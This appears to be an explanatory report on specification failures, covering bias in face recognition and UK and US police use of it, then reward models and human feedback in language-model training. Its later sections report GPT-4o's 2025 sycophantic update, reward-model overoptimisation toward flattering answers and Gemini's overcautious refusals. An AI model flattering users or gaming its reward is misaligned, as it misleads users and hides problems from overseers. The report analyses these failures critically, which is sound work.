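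These differences come partly from the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Most false matches are between people of the same sex and region, so a search for an East Asian woman has more than three times as many opportunities for a false match as a search for an eastern European woman. Dividing each group's rate by its number of people gives a rough error rate per comparison. The gap of 200 then shrinks to about 60, but the gap of 19 grows to about 50. The search results alone therefore make this second algorithm look much fairer to West African women than it is.

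Age and sex add to the effect of region. An algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023 falsely matched different Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about one in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

False negatives remain less predictable. In tests of an algorithm from the US company Clearview AI, Grother found that men were generally easier to recognise than women, but the reverse was true of teenagers. Searches ten years later missed 15.5 per cent of the women and 22.3 per cent of the men who had entered the database as young teenagers.

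### How much training data explains

NIST is now more definite about causes than it was in 2019. Its explainer attributes uneven false positives to developers who did not train their algorithms on diverse data or train them to equalise false positive rates. The training data affects the feature vector because a network learns to measure whatever separates the people in its training photographs. If few of them are West African, the network may not learn what distinguishes one West African face from another. The vectors of different West African faces may then lie close together, so strangers receive high similarity scores. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also names under-representation in training data as a possible cause of such a shift in scores.

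Training a model on equal numbers of people from each racial group does not necessarily remove the gap in error rates. In *Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition Using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mei Wang and Weihong Deng trained a standard model on photographs of 7,000 celebrities from each of four racial groups. The model was about 96 per cent accurate at verifying white faces but only about 94 per cent accurate on East Asian and African faces, so its error rate for those two groups was about one and a half times as high.

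An unbalanced training set can produce fairer results than a balanced one. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam and colleagues found less bias after training on African faces alone than after training on equal numbers from each group. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained 42 models on data with various proportions of men and women. Training on equal numbers did not make accuracy equal for the two sexes, and the gap was smallest when the data contained more images of men.

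These results fit the scaling law that Rolf and colleagues proposed, in which groups can differ both in how many examples they need and in how much error remains regardless of how many they get. The experiments rule out the assumption that training on equal numbers of faces from each group will equalize error rates. They do not show that data are unimportant, because the academic datasets are small by commercial standards and overall benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to false positives at the strict thresholds where NIST finds its largest gaps. The results for Chinese algorithms still suggest that training data matter a great deal.

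The objective developers optimize for also matters. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that developers who entered NIST's evaluations had a strong incentive to reduce false negatives overall. A company could therefore climb the rankings without doing anything about false matches between East Asian women. NIST's test had thus been part of an incomplete specification. The agency planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. It now publishes measures of each algorithm's gaps in error rates between demographic groups, and says some developers have addressed them since 2019.

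### Cameras, hair and facial structure

Poor photography mainly affects false negatives. NIST says it can create differences between groups when too little light hides detail in dark skin, too much light hides detail in fair skin, or a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people from an angle. These problems probably help to explain why Black people had the lowest false negative rate in the well-lit mugshots while people born in Africa and the Caribbean did worse at the border, although ageing between photographs may also have affected the mugshot results.

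An experiment with real cameras supports this explanation. For *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), Cook, Howard and colleagues had 11 commercial systems photograph 363 volunteers, then compared the images using a single leading algorithm. When the algorithm compared two photographs of the same person, it gave lower similarity scores to people whose skin reflected less light, and measured reflectance predicted the scores better than race did. The effect varied between camera systems and almost disappeared with the best one. Because the algorithm stayed the same, a company could have reduced the gap by changing its camera.

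Hairstyles explain some of the difference in error rates between men and women. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology* (2021), Albiero and colleagues selected images in which the same amount of the face was visible. This reduced women's apparent excess of false negatives, because hair had covered more of their faces. When the researchers also balanced make-up use, women had fewer false negatives than men. Photographs of two different women still tended to be more alike than those of two different men, which may explain why women have more false positives.

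The causes are different again in gender classification. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), by Muthukumar and colleagues, followed up the Gender Shades results by altering only the skin tone in photographs of faces. Neither this nor cropping out the hair had much effect on the classifier's answers. The researchers found signs that the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks mattered more, and that the classifier treated make-up as strong evidence that a face was female. Error rates can therefore differ by skin type even when skin tone does not cause the errors, and testing with photographs that varied only in skin tone would not have exposed this problem.

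Large gaps in false positive rates occur even with good photographs, so better photographs are not a general remedy. NIST says that poor images may widen or narrow these gaps, depending on the algorithm.

### The best algorithms and the systems in use

The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell security technology, argues that the 2019 study showed face recognition working far better across racial and other groups than many reports had suggested, and that the most accurate algorithms had no detectable gaps between groups. If bias were inherent in the technology, no company could have eliminated it. The association adds that the suppliers of those algorithms included companies that worked for the FBI and US border authorities, and that poor algorithms are less likely to reach the market. Idemia later reported near-identical false match rates across groups in one-to-one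 matching, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* (2022).

This is good evidence that large gaps are avoidable, but weaker evidence that they no longer matter, partly because the 2019 finding concerned false positives in one-to-many searches by a handful of algorithms. A buyer still has to check whether its own algorithm has a large gap.

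The association also argues that large ratios can be misleading when both error rates are tiny. It cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1 per cent for Black women, ten times the rate for white men but still only one comparison in a thousand. That rate may be tolerable for unlocking a phone, but errors accumulate in a search. If this algorithm compared a person separately with each of 1,000 others from the same group, the chance of at least one false match would be about 63 per cent for a Black woman and 10 per cent for a white man. An operator could raise the threshold to prevent most of these errors, but would then miss more true matches.

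The systems in use may also be much older than those at the top of NIST's tables. Grother lists outdated algorithms as a risk and urges owners to replace them regularly. In 2025, for instance, British police were still searching their national database with an algorithm whose error rates differed widely between racial groups. NIST tests prototypes that companies submit, which are not always the products they sell, so a company's customers may not have the algorithm that scored well.

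Images in use may also be worse than those in tests. The 2019 study included no surveillance video or pictures from the internet, and critics have faulted NIST for testing with better photographs than those in everyday use. NIST replies that false positive gaps do not depend on poor images, which is true but does not establish how much poor images worsen the errors. In an example from Grother, an algorithm gave a high similarity score when it compared a face of only 32 by 24 pixels with a sharper picture of someone else. Singal (2026) reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that quality scores do not always predict when matching will fail, so rejecting images with low scores is an imperfect safeguard.

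## Match thresholds and wrongful identification by police

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs shared by UK police forces. Officers who have a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera or a phone, can search these photographs for similar faces. How often a search points to an innocent person depends on the algorithm, the pictures and the match threshold, a setting that people choose. In 2024 police chiefs raised the threshold because of evidence of bias, then reversed the change the following month.

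### One algorithm at five thresholds

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec algorithm behind these searches. The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets and searched for them among about 180,000 images. Nearly all the images were custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others.

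With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the database, but a search for anyone else could return only the wrong people. The table shows how the results changed as the threshold rose.

| Threshold | Searches that found a person who was in the database | Searches that returned a stranger for a person who was not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
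| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 eliminated more than 90% of the false positives and lost less than one percentage point of true matches. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 eliminated the last few false positives but lost another 5.5 points of true matches. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to suspect an innocent person than to miss a guilty one, which can't be determined by testing the algorithm.

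### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

When strangers in one group tend to score higher than strangers in another, raising a shared threshold can reduce false positives in both groups but widen the ratio between them. In an invented example, the best-scoring stranger in each search averages 0.60 in group A and 0.65 in group B, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.70, 2.3 per cent of searches in group A and 15.9 per cent in group B return a stranger, a ratio of about seven. With a threshold of 0.80, the rates fall to 0.003 and 0.13 per cent, but the ratio rises above 40, because the same difference in average scores produces a larger ratio among rarer, higher scores.

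Cognitec's algorithm showed the same pattern. The table converts the laboratory's false positive rates into expected false alarms per 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database.

| Group | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 116 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Asian | 437 | 40 | 2 |
| Black | 510 | 55 | 6 |
| Black men | 268 | 4 | 0 |
| Black women | 716 | 99 | 12 |

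Raising the match threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cut false alarms for Black people by about nine-tenths, but the ratio of their false alarm rate to white people's rose from about 4 to more than 100. The exact ratio at 0.80 is unreliable because the white rate was so low that its standard error was as large as the rate itself, but the gap was far too large to be due to chance. Black women accounted for most of the false alarms among Black people at 0.80, which the average for all Black people partly conceals.

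At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the rates of missed matches became unequal. The algorithm missed 2 per cent of the Asian people, 9 per cent of the white people and 13 per cent of the Black people who were in the database. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise in this test, since the algorithm found Black and white people about equally often and the differences in false positives were too small to be statistically significant.

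A threshold of 0.85 may not suit the police. The test photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred still from a security camera is likely to give the right person a lower score, so a high threshold would miss more true matches. The national database is also about a hundred times as large as the test database, which gives an algorithm many more strangers to confuse with a suspect. The rates in the table are therefore useful for comparing groups and settings but do not predict the number of errors in police work.

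A false match harms the stranger whose custody photograph the search returns, and does no direct harm to the unknown person in the search picture. The two usually belong to the same group. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who these strangers would be if each group's share of police searches matched its share of arrests. The figures below are for a threshold of 0.70 and the laboratory's evenly mixed database.

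| Group | Share of searches | Share of top-ranked false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

When the laboratory instead assumed an equal number of searches for each group, Black women's share of the false matches rose to 37 per cent. So the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

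### The threshold change of 2024

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had some warning that errors differed between groups two years before police chiefs acted. The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the ministry tested an updated algorithm in 2022. The update returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but false positives were higher for women than for men, and performance varied between racial groups.

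In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a review by the National Physical Laboratory that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about the loss of "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month. According to Wilding and Boffey, the council's documents record complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

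The fall from 56 to 14 per cent is not enough to calculate how many useful leads the police lost. Both invented cases below fit the published figures. Each covers 1,000 searches and assumes the higher threshold eliminated all false leads.

| | Correct leads before | False leads before | Correct leads after | False leads after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: few suspects in the database | 190 | 370 | 140 | 0 |
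| Case 2: many suspects in the database | 480 | 80 | 140 | 0 |

In the first case, the police gave up 50 correct leads to avoid 370 false ones, which many people would consider a good trade. In the second, they gave up 340 correct leads to avoid 80 false ones. The council could have told these cases apart by following up a sample of the lost matches, but Wilding and Boffey mention no such check in their account of its documents.

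The number of leads was a proxy for identifying the right person, which is the purpose of the searches. The police also have a legal duty to consider equality between groups. A count of leads includes the wrong ones and leaves out accuracy and the effect on innocent people. It also favours lower thresholds, because lowering a threshold can never reduce the number of faces that pass it. By this count, the change would look like a failure even if every lost lead had been false.

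The council acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but it let the proxy override this omitted attribute. The omission was therefore no longer a blind spot. It was also not specification gaming by the algorithm, which exploited no loophole.

The forces may still have had a good reason to complain. If most security-camera pictures score poorly, the higher threshold could have hidden many real suspects, including violent ones. That would have been a reason to measure correct and false leads separately, or to try a threshold between the lower and higher ones. Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell the journalists which threshold the police were using.

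Police use of the searches kept growing. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" them and to check images against the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

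### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office defended the searches when it published the test results in December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) states that at the setting police use, the algorithm returns a match in over 99 per cent of searches for people who are in the database. This is a real strength, particularly for victims of crimes that might otherwise go unsolved. But the figure leaves out searches for people who are not in the database, where every match is false. In the laboratory's test, the rate reached 99 per cent only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower, where false positives differed most clearly between groups. Police are therefore probably using a setting at which the bias matters.

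The Home Office also relies on human review. A trained operator compares the faces and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who examines it again and must look for other evidence. The algorithm makes no decisions, and police treat its results as intelligence rather than evidence. If officers follow this procedure, a false match should do little harm to an innocent person. But the laboratory tested only the algorithm, so it did not measure how often reviewers reject false matches.

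Reviewers have a hard task because the algorithm picks strangers who look like the suspect. They also cannot tell from a match alone how likely it is to be right. Suppose one search in ten is for someone in the database, and the laboratory's rates at a threshold of 0.80 apply. In 1,000 searches for white women, about 99 would find the right person and one would return a stranger. In 1,000 searches for Black women, about 99 would find the right person but 89 would return a stranger, so nearly half of the matches would be wrong. Independent evidence, such as where the person was at the time of the crime, is more useful here than a second look at the same two photographs.

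The Home Office's other defence is that it has bought a replacement algorithm, which "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The purchase is encouraging, but the defence is incomplete because the old algorithm also had a setting, 0.85, at which demographic differences in false positives were not statistically significant. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights sent the Home Secretary a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), asking whether police would have to use the new algorithm at its unbiased settings, whether forces outside the pilot were still using the old one, and how many people police had wrongly arrested after a false identification.

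As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake. The Joint Committee on Human Rights later referred to allegations that police had arrested men from ethnic minorities after facial recognition errors. In one reported case, police arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away.

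In December 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement algorithm to be operational in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, states that forces will be able to introduce it "from next year". Outside any pilots, forces have presumably continued to use Cognitec's algorithm. The November announcement also describes the new algorithm as "without bias" and omits the earlier qualification about settings.

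### The 2026 inspection and the planned law

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, to examine whether the safeguards worked, and the inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, counts 291,341 searches by UK police in the year to 31 March 2026. Of these, 74 per cent returned at least one possible match, so officers had roughly 215,000 sets of results to assess.

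The inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on potential matches without enough checks. This is direct evidence against relying on human review to correct the algorithm's bias, although the summary does not give the share of cases in which review failed. Police also did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of the reason. These gaps make the absence of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes people who should no longer be in the database to false matches.

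The 74 per cent figure is higher than the 56 per cent that police recorded before the 2024 threshold change. The two figures may not cover the same searches, and a change in the pictures or the threshold could explain the increase. Still, the higher figure suggests that police did not settle on a setting close to the one that returned matches in only 14 per cent of searches.

The UK government plans a specific law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Under the plans announced in November, police technology would need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using a system. The framework would form part of a Police Reform Bill, according to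 EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The official who currently oversees police biometrics supports the framework but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

Compulsory testing alone would not have prevented the reversal in 2024, because the laboratory had already tested the algorithm and found the bias. A rule would also have to cover the threshold and require police to count false leads as well as all leads. The power to seek an injunction could make such a rule enforceable, but the government has not yet written the detailed code of practice.

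### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The best-documented wrongful arrests are in the United States. *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (CBS News, June 2026) put the number linked to facial recognition at "over a dozen in recent years". This figure covers only known cases, and it comes without the total number of searches needed to calculate an error rate. The true number could be higher, since a case may remain unknown if nobody tells the person that a face search led to the arrest.

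Some of the people arrested have sued. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent six months in jail and is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. She alleges in her complaint that police treated a facial recognition result as enough to arrest her, without corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

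For an arrest of this kind to happen, the algorithm must return the wrong person and the police must act on the result without discovering the error. A better algorithm or a higher threshold makes a wrong result less likely. Police can still miss an error from any algorithm that sometimes makes them, and they may become more likely to do so as errors become rarer and they have less reason to doubt a match.

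Alain Vizcay Osorio's case shows the second failure most clearly, if his allegations are correct. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In his complaint, reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he alleges that the department's policy already allowed facial recognition only as a source of leads and that the detective failed to verify his identity.

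In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. The judge ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that the detective was not immune from liability at this stage. Under this ruling, an officer who relies on a match alone may have to defend the arrest in court, even if the algorithm is usually accurate. The judge did not decide what the detective had done.

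## Language models and the people who rate their answers

Many requests to a language model have no single right answer, so developers ask people to judge the model's answers, then train the model to write answers those people would prefer. The specification therefore leaves out anything the raters overlook and includes anything that impresses them for the wrong reasons.

### How comparisons become a score

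Training begins with a model that has learned to predict text, which developers then usually train to imitate a set of good answers. Next, the model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual formula connecting scores with choices. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

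e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent probability of being the one a rater prefers. If one answer scores a point higher, its probability rises to 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

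The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers and the reward model's scores serve as the rewards. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting point. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that under the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the probability of an answer with reward r is proportional to

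(its probability before this stage) × e^(r/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller λ means harder optimisation.

This step can make a model almost always give the answer that only a majority of raters preferred. Suppose 73 per cent of raters prefer A to B, so that A's score is one point higher, and that the model initially gives the two answers equally often. After training with λ at 1, it will give A 73 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.5 the figure is 88 per cent, and with λ at 0.1 it is over 99.9 per cent. At that last setting the model almost never gives B, although more than a quarter of raters preferred it.

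### What the raters miss

Raters rarely represent the people who will use a model. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) note in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that the raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or over. The public cannot tell who the raters were for most other models. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that most preference datasets have little documentation of who rated the answers.

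Raters' instructions also matter, because each rater has to combine several qualities into one choice. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for truthfulness, while B scores 0.6 and 0.9. A rater who gives helpfulness 70 per cent of the weight will prefer A, by 0.78 to 0.69, while one who weights the two equally will prefer B, by 0.75 to 0.70. The reward model learns whichever weighting the developer's guidelines produced, so a user who needs the other weighting gets a worse answer.

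Raters also cannot check everything. Someone comparing two medical answers in a few minutes can tell which is longer, friendlier or more confident, but perhaps not which is correct. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score. Length, formatting and an authoritative tone are easier to produce than sound reasoning, so training tends to increase them.

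Gans separates the two influences by writing the reward as

r = αq + (1−α)s

where q is an answer's true quality, s is a spurious feature that raters happen to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on quality. Take α = 0.7. A plain, accurate answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.2 scores 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. A weaker but more flattering answer with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 scores 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69, and wins. The better answer would win only if α were above about 0.78.

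A reward model can have this fault and still look useful. In Gans's example, α = 0.6 and three possible answers have qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The worst answer has so much of the spurious feature that it gets the highest reward, 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the best answer. But the language model initially gives the worst answer only 2 per cent of the time and each of the others 49 per cent, so reward and quality are positively correlated. The table shows the results of Gans's formula for this example at several strengths of penalty.

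| λ | Average reward | Average quality | Share of worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 69% |
| Close to 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 100% |

Moderate optimisation against a reward model helps because it mostly replaces middling answers with the best ones. Harder optimisation makes answers worse because it selects the rare ones that the reward model overrates. Unlike the decline in the theorem on omitted attributes, this one does not depend on competition for a limited resource.

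### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company missed the problem.

The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI has not published figures that separate their effects.

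Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The company gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

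Those numbers were less independent of the training than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, how often users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If training on those buttons had taught the model to flatter, the tests would tend to count the flattery as an improvement. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The buttons record only whether users like an answer at the time, and an answer they like can still leave them worse off later.

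By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later wrote that the testers had been "picking up on a blind spot in our other evals and metrics", and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. The case supports taking vague human unease seriously, but it is only one case, and OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless.

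### Whose opinions the models express

Flattery adapts to whoever is asking. Raters may also shift a model's default views towards those of one part of the population. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American public. They compared the answers of nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 demographic groups. For each question they calculated

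alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers and the distance is how many steps along the answer scale, on average, one set of responses must move to match the other. If everyone in a group picks the first of four answers and the model always picks the second, alignment is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The table shows average alignment for two OpenAI models: davinci, which had learned only from text, and text-davinci-003, which also had training on human feedback.

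| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The later model, text-davinci-003, was closer to richer and more liberal people, whereas davinci was slightly closer to poorer and more conservative ones. The larger change was that text-davinci-003 matched every group less well. On most questions it put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer, while real groups were divided. For instance, it expressed over 99 per cent approval of Joe Biden. Hard optimisation could have turned majorities into near-unanimity, as the formula for reinforcement learning would predict, but the study did not test this explanation.

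OpenAI's feedback-trained models best expressed the views of groups that resembled InstructGPT's raters, and people aged 65 and over were among the groups they represented worst. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this does not prove the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the models trained only on text, so human feedback does not always cause such a shift.

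Later evidence makes a single political explanation even less likely. Elle put 493 survey questions to seven openly available reward models and treated their scores for the possible answers as opinions. These opinions were closest to those of people from the American South with less formal education, almost the reverse of the earlier result. The order of the 60 groups by closeness was similar across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67. But three of the models came from the same project, so shared data may explain part of the similarity. Elle also found no evidence that describing a group in the prompt steers a reward model away from its biases.

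High alignment scores may also be misleading. OpenAI's ada scored higher than the much larger davinci for all four groups in the table. A model that spreads its answers across the options may match a divided public fairly well without having learned much about anyone's opinions.

Studies of newer language models have moved from measuring default opinions to testing whether a model can represent a particular group on request. *Speak vs. Know* (October 2026) summarizes this work and reports that describing a group to a model, or giving it examples, can narrow the gaps in opinion but not close them. Results also depend heavily on how researchers word the questions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. The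 simulated answers were least reliable for racial groups.

Choosing a model by its country of origin does not seem to solve the problem. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) compared two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen2.5, with two American ones, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on surveys from both countries. All four missed much of the variety of opinion among people with the same income or education. A company that replaced a survey with any of these models would therefore risk getting only one typical opinion for each group.

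### Prejudice against a dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method that linguists use with human listeners to look for prejudice that language models do not express openly. They showed models text in African American English or standard American English and, without mentioning race, asked what the writer was like. In some pairs of texts only the dialect differed, as in "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

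The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Across the models, the associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in a series of studies since 1933. All the models were also less likely to match speakers of the dialect with jobs. They associated the dialect least with jobs such as professor and psychologist, and most with jobs such as cook and guard. In hypothetical trials, the models more often recommended convicting speakers of the dialect and sentencing them to death.

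Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and text with errors, and found that a general dislike of non-standard writing does not adequately explain the models' bias against African American English. Training on human feedback did not help, and it widened the gap between the models' direct answers about race and their assessments of people based on dialect. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the top adjectives were all positive, but for text in African American English they were all negative.

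A plausible explanation is that raters see one conversation at a time. They can mark down an openly racist answer, but they can't see prejudice based on dialect, which appears only when someone compares a model's judgments of two writers. If this is right, the absence of racist statements was a poor proxy for fair treatment.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, looking for the problem in more recent models and at an earlier point in the process. They took 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a program to translate them into African American English, which they call African American Language. After translation, all 17 models picked the better answer less often, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One request was for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the request was in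 standard English, but an answer that gave out a PIN when it was in African American English.

All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to the standard version of a text than to its machine translation. On 2,365 pairs translated by people, however, only six significantly preferred standard English, while nine preferred the dialect. Unnatural machine translations may explain part of this difference, since speakers of the dialect rated one set of the translation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The test with human translations was also imperfect, because the reward models had to score the texts without an accompanying request. The evidence for lower accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for generally lower scores for the dialect, and neither result measures how far current language models share GPT-4's prejudice.

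### Gemini's images of people

Correcting a known bias can create a new blind spot. In February 2024 Google paused image generation of people in Gemini, its AI assistant, after users who asked for historical figures received, among other things, pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War.

Image generators often depict doctors or executives mostly as white men, and Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that this tuning had failed to account for requests that clearly should not produce a range. Showing a person of any ethnicity is reasonable in a picture of someone walking a dog, but not in a picture of a German soldier in 1943. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

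Google's designers had noticed that one attribute, variety, was missing, and they added it without specifying when it should apply. The historical images would have passed a test that counted only how many kinds of people appeared. Google did not say which tests it had run. It began letting users generate images of people again in August 2024, with a new image model and at first only for paying users.

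### Models that grade other models

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use language models, which can grade thousands of answers cheaply. Developers might use a grader from a different company to catch mistakes that the model being graded could not, but this works only if the two models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. After the researchers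 accounted for accuracy, coming from the same company added only about two percentage points to the rate of agreement.

If a grader shares a model's mistake, it marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. They underestimated stronger models because they could not recognise correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if each employer had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the result shows that having employers use different models may do little to protect an applicant whom one model misjudges.

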